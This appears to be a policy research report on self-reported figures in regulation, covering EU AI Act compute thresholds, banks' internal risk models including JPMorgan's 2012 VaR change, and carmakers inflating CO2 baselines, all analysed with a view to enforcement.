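For some developers, contesting a model's classification will be a better option than understating its training compute. Estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so a model just above the threshold in 2026 may well be far behind the leading models, and its developer could honestly argue this. The leading developers would gain little from a small understatement, because a model at five times the threshold would still be at 3.5 times after a 30% reduction.

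### Designation, evaluations and fines

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if the developer failed to notify it, or if the model is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists criteria for designating models below the threshold, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A developer whose model is designated on the Annex 13 criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

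The Commission can also demand information and evaluate models. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft, the Commission could require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure.

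These powers are better suited to checking what a model can do than how much compute went into it. An evaluator with the weights could confirm the number of parameters, one of the two inputs to the 6 × P × D formula. The weights don't show the number of training tokens or the amount of discarded synthetic data, so the Commission needs the developer's records to check those.

*Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, including by failing to notify, and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Negligence is enough, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a developer left out a training stage on purpose. It would have more trouble fining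 a developer for a documented estimate within 30% of the true figure, because its own guidelines allow that margin.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, who predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt a company more than a single penalty. The article also describes an anonymous reporting tool for employees and contractors, who are most likely to know that a developer left something out of its compute count.

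### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office enforces these rules within the European Commission and prefers to start with informal talks. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with developers as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

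The AI Office made its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set asked about safety, security and external evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

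In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a dispute over a compute estimate, but that is weak evidence that developers have counted their compute honestly, because the requests were mainly about other subjects.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The organisations write that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. On testing, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers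 tell it.

### Staying below the line through efficiency

A developer can stay below the threshold without misreporting anything, because more efficient methods reduce the training compute it has to count. If a model would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train with the developer's old methods, methods twice as efficient need only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer has no duty to notify on the basis of compute. Under an effective-compute rule, the developer would have a reason to understate the same efficiency gain.

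Post-training can have a similar effect. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. o1-high scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning before each answer. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If a developer added 10% in post-training to a model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

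The exclusions widen the gap between compute and capability. Experiments that lead to more efficient training methods don't count, and neither does training a teacher model. A developer could train a very large teacher and sell only a small model that imitates it. The teacher might need its own notification, since the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product. But the guidelines don't specify whether training another model is such a process.

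By late July 2026 the Commission had not used its power to adjust the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) drew on an internal note to list a review among that year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

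Until the threshold changes, the Commission can designate a highly capable model that falls below it. The developer's additional obligations then begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so a developer that stays below the threshold through efficiency has no additional obligations before then. If a developer crosses the threshold and hides it, the obligations apply from the moment of crossing, and the developer can be fined for the whole period.

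## Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

The European Commission has been able to fine AI developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how developers count their compute when a penalty depends on the result. Banks have worked under a comparable arrangement since the late 1990s. International rules let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and a bank that reports less risk needs less capital. Researchers can later compare those estimates with actual defaults and trading losses, which makes understatement easier to detect in banking than in AI.

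### How a lower estimate reduces required capital

A bank's capital is the funding it gets from its shareholders rather than from depositors and lenders. If loans go bad, shareholders lose their money first, so more capital makes a bank safer. Banks usually want less of it, because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards for bank capital, and governments turn them into law. A bank must have capital equal to a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets, which it calculates by multiplying each asset by a weight that rises with the asset's risk. With a basic requirement of 8%, a €1 million loan needs €80,000 of capital if its weight is 100% and €40,000 if its weight is 50%.

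Under the standardised approach, regulators set the weights. Basel II, the Committee's 2004 standard, gave banks an alternative. With its supervisor's approval, a bank can estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and in the advanced version also the share of the loan it would lose. It enters these estimates into a formula that the Committee wrote. For a loan to a company, the formula amounts to

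capital per euro lent = share lost × (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate) × adjustment for the length of the loan

The "very bad year" is one expected once in a thousand years. The formula derives the rate for that year from the average, so the bank doesn't estimate it.

Suppose a bank would lose 45% after a default on a loan that runs for two and a half years. If the bank puts the average default rate at 1%, the formula gives a default rate of 14.0% for the very bad year and requires 7.4 cents of capital per euro lent. If the bank puts the average at 0.5%, the rate for the very bad year falls to 9.8% and the requirement to 5.6 cents. On €1 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the required capital by about €18 million. It would also be hard to prove wrong quickly, because the two estimates differ by only five defaults per 1,000 borrowers in an average year,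 and actual defaults vary from year to year.

Banks measure the risk of their trading portfolios with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small percentage of days. If a bank's one-day VaR is $100 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The original capital rules scaled the one-day VaR up to ten days and multiplied the result by at least three. Banks also use VaR internally to limit how much risk their traders take.

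### JPMorgan's new risk model in January 2012

The best-documented case concerns the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the case from nearly 90,000 documents, recorded phone calls and the bank's task force report.

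In late 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets because stricter capital rules were coming. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, proposed a $13 billion reduction, with $7 billion coming from changes to the risk models and only $2 billion from reducing trades. At a capital requirement of 8%, the model changes would have freed $560 million of capital without the bank having to sell any positions.

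A few weeks later, the traders broke a separate, internal limit. The bank limited the office's one-day VaR to $95 million, measured at the 95% level, and its own total to $125 million. On 16 January the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the $125 million limit, and the bank stayed over it for four days.

The office's chief risk officer told the bank's chief risk officer that two remedies were under way. The traders were offsetting some positions and, "most importantly", a new VaR model was close to approval and would cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. On 23 January the bank's chief risk officer and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary bank-wide VaR limit of $140 million until the end of the month, by which time the new model was due.

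The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it to the positions of 27 January. The office's VaR for that day was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The bank had considered lowering the office's limit to $70 million at the same time but left it at $95 million. The traders therefore went from $37 million above the limit to $29 million below it without reducing their risk.

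They used the extra room under the limit to enlarge the portfolio. Its net notional value (the amount of debt its contracts covered) rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. On 6 April, the new model still gave a VaR of only $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million, about twice the limit.

Part of the difference came from mistakes. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, built and ran the model. He had never designed a VaR model before. Each trading day he typed data into several spreadsheets, which often took hours. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as he had intended. The bank's task force concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. Hagan had also added a component that nobody had reviewed.

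The bank's Model Review Group had warned that the spreadsheets were "error prone" and asked for an automated system, but it approved the model before that system existed, and the bank never built it. The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months, but according to the task force, the review group did not compare their results.

The portfolio's reported losses reached about $719 million by the end of March, $2 billion in May and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. The office had received a different risk measure, which estimated that the positions held on 22 February could lose $6.3 billion in a year of severe market stress. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. The estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the traders added many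 more positions in March.

On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and disclosed the $2 billion loss in connection with its quarterly report. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, that report described the bank's disclosure controls as effective. The bank later argued that it had not needed to disclose the new model earlier, because it had reversed the change by the time it filed the report, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. On that reading of the rules, a bank could use a lenient method for most of a quarter and never tell investors, provided it switched back before filing.

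### Evidence of motive at JPMorgan

Judging by the documents, the office almost certainly wanted lower figures. Hagan told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he was instructed to design models that would reduce risk-weighted assets. During the breach, repeated emails presented the new VaR model as the solution. The bank's task force found some evidence that this pressure made the review group work faster, and that the group may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result.

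People who want lower figures can also sincerely believe that the old ones were too high. Hagan and the traders said they believed this, and Hagan gave a reason. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about five trading days in a hundred, or 12 or 13 days a year, but he said that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR once in the previous year. If he was right, the old model was clearly too cautious for 2011, but this is much weaker evidence about 2012, when the portfolio was growing fast. Work on the new models had also begun in the summer of 2011, well before the breach, and the bank says that one purpose was to comply with new Basel rules.

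The Subcommittee also concluded that the traders rushed the model through so that they could take more risk, which the bank denied. Dimon's testimony that the model "allowed them to take more risk" describes its effect, not anyone's purpose. Martin-Artajo and three others central to the events refused to be interviewed, and the Subcommittee could not subpoena them. Its inference is still reasonable, because the January emails directly tie the approval date to the end of the "limit issues".

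The evidence suggests that the spreadsheet error was accidental. Hagan had written that his method should be conservative. When investigators showed him the traders' forecast of a 44% cut in VaR, he said the traders had been "dreaming", and he was visibly surprised to learn that the actual cut was 50%. The error survived because it lowered a figure that everyone wanted lower. If it had doubled the VaR instead, somebody would probably have checked the formula quickly.

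Hagan's next idea was closer to deliberate cherry-picking. The capital rules used different calculations for different credit derivatives, and regulators gave banks leeway in sorting them. In March he proposed sorting the office's positions to give the lowest total, which he described as finding the best result of "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". Two colleagues told him by phone to stop putting such things in emails. The bank then let him sort the existing positions to minimise the total, and later new ones too, on condition that no position could move once he had placed it. This stopped him from re-sorting them whenever markets moved, but he could still choose the most favourable split at the start.

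The traders also used discretion to report smaller losses. Market prices for credit derivatives come as a range, and the office had normally valued its positions near the middle. In late January it began to pick more favourable prices within the range, and by the end of March this had reduced its reported losses by about $500 million. In May the bank's controller reviewed these valuations and found them consistent with industry practice, apart from a few that fell outside the range.

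A month later the bank changed its mind. Its investigators had listened to recorded calls in which the traders disparaged their own valuations, and the bank decided that the traders had not acted in good faith. It restated its first-quarter results to add $660 million of losses. The prices had been available to the controller in May, but the evidence of intent came from the recordings, which existed only because the British regulator requires firms to record calls about trading. A reviewer who had seen only the figures would probably have agreed with the controller.

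JPMorgan Chase announced in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that it had replaced the managers responsible, taken back as much of their pay as it could, and halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. It also reported orders from two federal regulators, and its board approved more systematic reporting to directors on model approvals. According to the filing, others, including regulators, might draw different conclusions from the facts.

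### Studies of many banks

One bank's emails can't show how common understatement is. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined individual loans in Germany and concluded that banks systematically underreported risk once they could use their own models. Banks introduced the models in stages, so at any one time some loans were under the new approach and some under the old. This let the researchers compare the two groups in the same economic conditions.

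In a working version of the study, Behn and colleagues report that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. In the earlier example, an estimate of 0.5% instead of 1% reduced required capital by a quarter. With the same formula, an estimate of 1% instead of 2% would reduce it by a fifth.

An underestimate like this need not be dishonest. The German banks began using their models around the time of the financial crisis, and a model fitted to good years will predict too few defaults in bad ones. Two other results are harder to explain this way. Underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it, whereas an unexpected recession should cause similar errors at all banks. And an early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights but higher default rates, loss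 rates and interest rates. The banks seem to have charged borrowers for risk that they did not report to the regulator.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Behn and colleagues argue that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. Their data support their criticism of the models more strongly than they support this proposal. Banks can respond to simple rules too, for example by making the riskiest loans that a fixed risk weight allows.

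Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), separated bias from real differences between borrowers by studying syndicated loans, in which a group of banks shares a single loan to a large company. Each American bank in the syndicate reports its own estimate of the probability that the company will default, so any difference between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower, and the effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. It also appeared when Plosser and Santos compared a bank with itself at other times, so a permanent difference in modelling style is an unlikely cause. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that the gap in default estimates could reach one percentage point across a portfolio, enough to raise the portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

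Banks with little capital may have weaker modelling teams, but carelessness alone probably doesn't explain why their estimates were too low on average, since careless estimates should be too high about as often as too low. Plosser and Santos also found that these banks' estimates explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which is consistent with both carelessness and bias.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used reports from large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2012 to count exceptions, the days on which a bank's trading losses exceeded its reported VaR. At the 99% level, a bank should have about 0.6 exceptions a quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the next quarter, which means its reported VaR had become less reliable. The effect was stronger during periods of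 stress across the financial system, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

A market shock could reduce a bank's capital and also produce more exceptions, without any underreporting. Begley and colleagues therefore used the fact that, under the Basel rules, the reward for underreporting changes abruptly at a certain number of exceptions. They found that banks' behaviour also changed at that number, which market shocks alone would not explain.

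The main alternative explanation for differences between banks is that their models differ for legitimate reasons. Banks lend to different customers, have data from different years, and work under different bankruptcy laws, which affect how much they recover after a default. The Basel Committee reported in 2013 that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for loans reflected real differences in their assets. An IMF-sponsored article quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warns against assuming that a bank with low risk weights is gaming the system.

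This is a good argument against judging a bank by its average risk weight. It is weaker against these three studies, because each links low estimates to how much a bank would benefit from them. There is no obvious reason for legitimate differences in data or law to vary with a bank's need for capital. But the studies find a tendency across many banks, and can't identify which estimates were dishonest or whether anyone chose them deliberately.

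### Supervisory approval and comparisons

Supervisors have to approve a model before a bank may use it to calculate capital, but this did not work well at JPMorgan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor, received notices in January 2012 about the new VaR model and the expected drop in VaR, and asked no questions. In November it told the bank that several VaR models had not gone through proper internal review and that others lacked the required approval. Models that a bank uses only for its own risk limits need no approval, so they could get much less scrutiny than nearly identical models used to calculate capital. The Senate report recommends that supervisors investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk.

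The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk in April 2011, nine months before the breach. It called for independent validation and for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise and influence to question a model. JPMorgan had a Model Review Group, written action plans and a formal approval process, but nobody who would refuse to approve the model. The group identified the model's main weakness, its manual spreadsheets, and still approved it while the traders were pressing for it.

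The European Central Bank (ECB) tried a more intensive approach. Between 2016 and 2021, in its Targeted Review of Internal Models, it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The review raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the models it examined by about 12%, or €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, that increase would mean €22 billion more capital. The review shows that inspectors with access to a bank's data can find and correct understated risk, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall was strategic. It also took five years and a very large staff. The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use internal models.

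Supervisors can check banks' models with less effort by giving every bank the same imaginary portfolio and comparing the results. Because the assets are identical, any differences must come from the models. In the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise on loans, most banks' results were close together, but the choice of model could move an outlier's capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. The method identifies outliers, which may have good reasons for their estimates. It can't reveal an error that most banks share, and a bank that knows it is being tested might be more careful than usual.

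### Backtesting with a rising multiplier

For trading risk, the rules include an automatic check. Each year the bank counts its exceptions over about 250 trading days, and the count determines the multiplier on its VaR. An accurate 99% model should have two or three. The original multiplier is 3 for up to four exceptions and jumps to 3.4 at five, the point that Begley and colleagues used. It then rises in steps to 3.85 at nine and 4 at ten or more.

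The penalty for underreporting VaR can be smaller than the benefit. Suppose a bank's true VaR is 1, it reports a fraction of that, and its daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution. The typical results are as follows.

| Reported share of true VaR | Expected exceptions a year | Multiplier | Capital charge (share × multiplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3 or 3.4 | 2.7 or 3.1 |
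| 80% | 8 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 31 | 4 | 2.0 |

The multiplier can rise by at most a third, so it can't cancel an understatement of more than a quarter. A bank that understates its risk by a fifth gains nothing, but one that reports half its true risk cuts its capital charge by a third. The Committee's revised trading rules allow the same proportional increase, from 1.5 to 2. The main deterrent to large understatements is that supervisors presume a model is faulty once it reaches ten exceptions, and can stop the bank from using it.

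Small understatements are hard to distinguish from bad luck. An accurate model will have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should will still have four or fewer in about 44% of years.

Backtesting also relies on honest reports of daily losses. On 10 April 2012 JPMorgan's traders first reported a loss of $6 million. Ninety minutes later, after an argument between two of them, they reported $400 million. Four days earlier, the new model had put the whole office's VaR at $68 million, so a backtest would have counted only the second figure as an exception, meaning a loss larger than the VaR.

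### The 72.5% output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, a limit that applies whether or not supervisors detect that a bank has understated its risks. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. A bank with standardised risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and a capital requirement of 8% would therefore need at least €5.8 billion of capital, even if its own models gave a lower figure.

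| Bank's own estimate | Figure that counts | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| €80 billion | €80 billion | €6.4 billion |
| €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €40 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

Once the bank's estimate is below the floor of €72.5 billion, lowering it further doesn't reduce the capital the bank must hold. But a bank whose true figure is €80 billion could still understate it by €7.5 billion and hold €600 million less capital. The floor also applies to the total across portfolios, so a bank can underestimate the risk of one portfolio if its estimates for the others are high enough to keep the total above the floor.

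The floor penalises banks that really are safe. If the €40 billion figure is accurate, the floor still makes the bank hold €5.8 billion of capital instead of €3.2 billion, and the bank could take on much riskier loans with the same standardised weights without needing any more. This is the strongest argument against the floor, since regulators introduced internal models to make capital follow risk. The studies of understatement weaken this argument, because capital based on biased estimates doesn't follow risk very well either.

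Governments are introducing the floor in stages. In the European Union it began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026, and is due to reach the full 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the bank with a true figure of €80 billion could still save €2 billion of capital by understating its risk. The United Kingdom is due to start at 60% in January 2027.

After the financial crisis, the United States made its largest banks calculate their capital ratios both with their own models and with the regulators' standard method. They must meet the requirements with the lower ratio, which works like a floor set at 100% of the standard calculation. In July 2023 US regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk. Banks strongly opposed the proposal, and the regulators began redrafting it.

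## European carmakers and the CO2 baseline

Around 2018, European carmakers had a reason to overstate their cars' CO2 emissions, because the European Union was about to use their figures as the baseline for its next targets. An AI developer facing a test for doubled progress, like Anthropic's, would have a similar reason to overstate its baseline.

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells in a year. The official figures come from a laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed series of speeds while instruments collect its exhaust. Across all manufacturers, the limit was 130 grams per kilometre (g/km) until 2019 and 95 g/km from 2020, adjusted for the weight of each manufacturer's cars.

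### The 2021 starting point

The 95 g/km limit referred to the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a test from the 1970s. In September 2017 the EU began to replace it with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer, includes more demanding driving and uses a more realistic vehicle weight. Most cars get a higher figure in the new test, so the EU had to convert the limit, and nobody knew the right conversion rate in advance. The EU decided to calculate it from the cars registered in 2020, for which manufacturers had to report both figures:

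limit in WLTP terms = 95 × (average WLTP emissions in 2020 / average NEDC emissions in 2020)

The European Commission proposed setting the limits for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from the 2021 starting point, so an error in the conversion would carry over into both limits.

The Commission judged compliance in 2020 only by the old test, so a manufacturer could declare a high WLTP figure that year without coming any closer to breaking the limit. Suppose a car emits 95 g/km in the old test and 110 in WLTP. If the manufacturer declares 110, its limit from 2021 is 110. Declaring 115.5 instead raises that limit to 115.5, and the manufacturer can then get almost 5% below it by certifying the same car at 110 a year later.

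*CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, by the German environmental research institute Oeko-Institut, says the Commission created this incentive by accident. The institute had described the incentive in October 2017, before anyone had published evidence that carmakers were responding to it.

### What an inflated baseline does to a percentage cut

If the baseline is too high by a fraction i and the law requires a cut of r, the real cut is

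real cut = 1 − (1 + i)(1 − r)

*Documents reveal*, by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, gives the example of a car that truly emits 100 g/km of CO2 but whose manufacturer raises the measured figure to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5 g/km, which is only 6.5% below the true figure.

The table applies the formula to the 15% cut for 2025 and to the EU's two cuts for 2030, 37.5% (adopted in 2019) and 55% (adopted in 2023).

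| Cut required by law | Real cut if the baseline is 4.8% too high | Real cut if it is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| 37.5% | 34.5% | 31.3% |
| 55% | 52.8% | 50.5% |

Inflating the baseline by 10% removes more than half of the 15% cut but less than a tenth of the 55% cut. A manufacturer can therefore weaken the first target after a change of baseline more than any later one. The 100% cut that the EU has adopted for 2035 requires zero emissions whatever the baseline, but the Commission has since proposed reducing the cut to 90%.

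### The Commission's findings in 2018

Under the new test, a manufacturer measures a car's emissions under the supervision of an approval authority, then declares a value for official use. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared the measured and declared values in 114 sets of data. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that declared values were on average 4.5% higher, and AFP's *EU carmakers inflating emissions to skew carbon targets* reports differences of up to 13% for some models. Under the old test, declared values had typically been about 4% lower than measured ones.

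The rules had changed as well as the incentive, which may explain part of the reversal. The old rules let a manufacturer declare a value slightly below the measurement, while the new ones forbid this and require a margin of 1% above it if the manufacturer ran only one test. Manufacturers also have a legitimate reason to add a margin, because a declared value that is too low can make cars fail later checks on the production line. However, the new rules did not set an upper limit on the declared value.

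The JRC also reported some evidence that manufacturers were setting up their test cars to produce high emissions in the new test and low emissions in the old one. According to Commission documents obtained by Transport & Environment, carmakers switched off the function that stops the engine when the car is stationary, started with depleted batteries so that the engine had to recharge them, and adjusted the gear changes. These methods are harder to explain as caution. Transport & Environment's example assumes that the methods added another 5%, but the JRC's published comparison covers only the gap between declared and measured values.

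The carmakers' association, ACEA, replied that this was not an industry-wide problem and that deliberately inflating the figures would be counterproductive, according to Autovista24's *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing*. PSA, which made Peugeots and Citroëns, told AFP there was "no cheating" at the group. Within days, ACEA also backed the Commission's proposed remedies.

Carmakers had a reason not to inflate their figures. Many countries tax cars by their official CO2 emissions, so a manufacturer that overstates them makes its cars more expensive than its rivals'. Transport & Environment concluded that inflating the figures could work only if all carmakers cooperated, and asked the Commission to investigate them for collusion.

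For 2021 to 2024, the EU converted each manufacturer's limit using that manufacturer's own ratio, so a company could loosen its own limit whatever its rivals did. The argument that a single company has little to gain from inflating its figures is stronger for 2025 and later, when the starting point is an average across the industry. A manufacturer with a tenth of all sales that inflated its figures by 10% would raise that average by only about 1%, and its rivals would get the same benefit.

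### The switch to measured values

The Commission proposed calculating the starting point from measured values, collected for every new car registered in 2020. The EU adopted this method in a regulation in April 2019, before the baseline year began. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), written for the JRC, used data from 11.4 million cars to calculate a starting point of 110.1 g/km. This gives a limit of 93.6 g/km for 2025 and 49.5 g/km for 2030.

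Declared values in 2020 were still 4.8% higher than measured ones on average. If the EU had used the declared values, the limits would have been about 98.1 and 51.9 g/km, so the change in the law made the 2025 limit about 4.5 g/km stricter.

Some manufacturers reported no measured value for a car but did report test results for the most and least economical versions of its model family. For cars without a hybrid drive, the JRC then used the result for the most economical version if it had one. This made it harder for manufacturers to raise the baseline by leaving values out. The JRC also excluded about 75,000 cars whose measured values were higher than the declared ones, which the rules don't allow. A third of these cars belonged to two Mitsubishi model families. A mix-up between two kinds of measurement for plug-in hybrids probably explains the values for one of the two families.

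The remedy was incomplete because the EU kept using declared values for the limits from 2021 to 2024. That may be why the excess was no smaller in 2020 than in 2018, even though the Commission had publicly complained about it. The excess varied a lot between companies. Suarez and colleagues found that it averaged less than 2% at Hyundai and Kia but more than 6% at Seat and Ford's German company, and that it exceeded 15% for some individual cars. The low figures suggest that a company can pass production checks without a 6% margin, though a company whose cars vary more might need a larger one. 2020 was the only year for which manufacturers had to calculate measured values for every car, so the same comparison can't show whether the margins shrank once they were no longer useful.

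Using measured values also doesn't stop carmakers from setting up a car to perform badly in the test. The new test's rules correct for energy that flows into or out of the battery, which should remove much of the benefit of starting with a depleted one. To address the other methods, Commission officials wanted to make carmakers configure a vehicle the same way for both tests, AFP reports. The Commission revised the conversion procedure in December 2018 to close such loopholes, according to *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values* by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

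The conversion formula has another weakness, which is that it divides by the old NEDC figure. If two manufacturers' cars both emit 115 g/km in the new test, one manufacturer might report 100 in the old test while the other uses every permitted trick to get 95. The first then has a ratio of 1.15 and a converted limit of 109, and the second has a ratio of 1.21 and a limit of 115. The EU meant the conversion to keep the limits as strict as before, which also preserved the advantage of the manufacturer that had exploited the old test more.

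### The gap between laboratory and road

Under the old test, carmakers had the usual incentive to report low emissions and many legal ways to do it. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how carmakers removed optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks from test cars, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars. Carmakers also paid the outside facilities that ran the tests, a conflict of interest that arises in pollution audits too.

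Suarez and colleagues add that cars were tested at a lower weight than in real use, even with only a driver inside. A manufacturer could also apply one car's result to versions with up to 4% higher emissions. Each of these allowances is small, but a manufacturer could combine them.

ICCT has tracked the consequences by comparing official figures with drivers' own fuel records. In the table, a gap of 37% means cars' CO2 emissions on the road were 37% higher than their official figures. The table's data come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) and, for 2018, from earlier ICCT work.

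| Cars registered in | Official test | Evidence from the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' records | about 37% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' records | about 8% |
| 2021 | WLTP | Fuel meters in the cars | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Fuel meters in the cars | 19% |

The size of the gap depends on whose driving the researchers measure. Wheels within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures* cites ICCT's 2017 report, which put the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2016. The table's jump between 2018 and 2021 is also misleading, because drivers' records show a gap of only 11–12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. But each source shows the gap growing while the test stays the same.

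No laboratory can reproduce traffic, hills and winter weather, so a wide gap can exist even if nobody exploited the test. A constant gap would do little harm to a policy based on percentage cuts. A growing gap matters more, because it means that part of the officially reported progress didn't happen.

### How much of the improvement was real

Reynaert and Sallee studied that growth using a Dutch fuel-card company's records of 24 million visits to filling stations by about 266,000 drivers. The card recorded how much fuel each driver bought, and the driver typed in the car's mileage, so the researchers could calculate the car's actual fuel consumption.

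The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was fairly stable for models released before 2007, the year the EU announced its first binding limits. It then grew from 12–20% to almost 55% for models released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while actual consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. After adjusting for other influences, Reynaert and Sallee conclude that around 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

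Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could explain a large gap, but it would explain a growing one only if their driving had become steadily less economical. The gap still grew when Reynaert and Sallee compared versions of the same model and controlled for the date, the distance driven and the age of the car, although controlling for age reduced the increase from 41 to 34 percentage points. The gap grew at every major manufacturer, and differences between models did not widen, which suggests a practice common across the industry.

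The evidence can't show what happened in any particular test. Some of the growth may come from technology that saves more fuel in the laboratory than on the road, which a carmaker could have adopted in good faith. The timing still makes the policy the most likely cause. The EU set the limits so that no manufacturer already met them, and carmakers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had changed nothing.

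Reynaert and Sallee then used a model of the European car market to study who gained from false fuel figures. A buyer who believes a false figure may choose the wrong car. But the manufacturer saves the cost of meeting the limit honestly and passes part of the saving on in lower prices. In their simulations, buyers gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost from choosing the wrong car, so they came out ahead even when the false figures fooled them completely.

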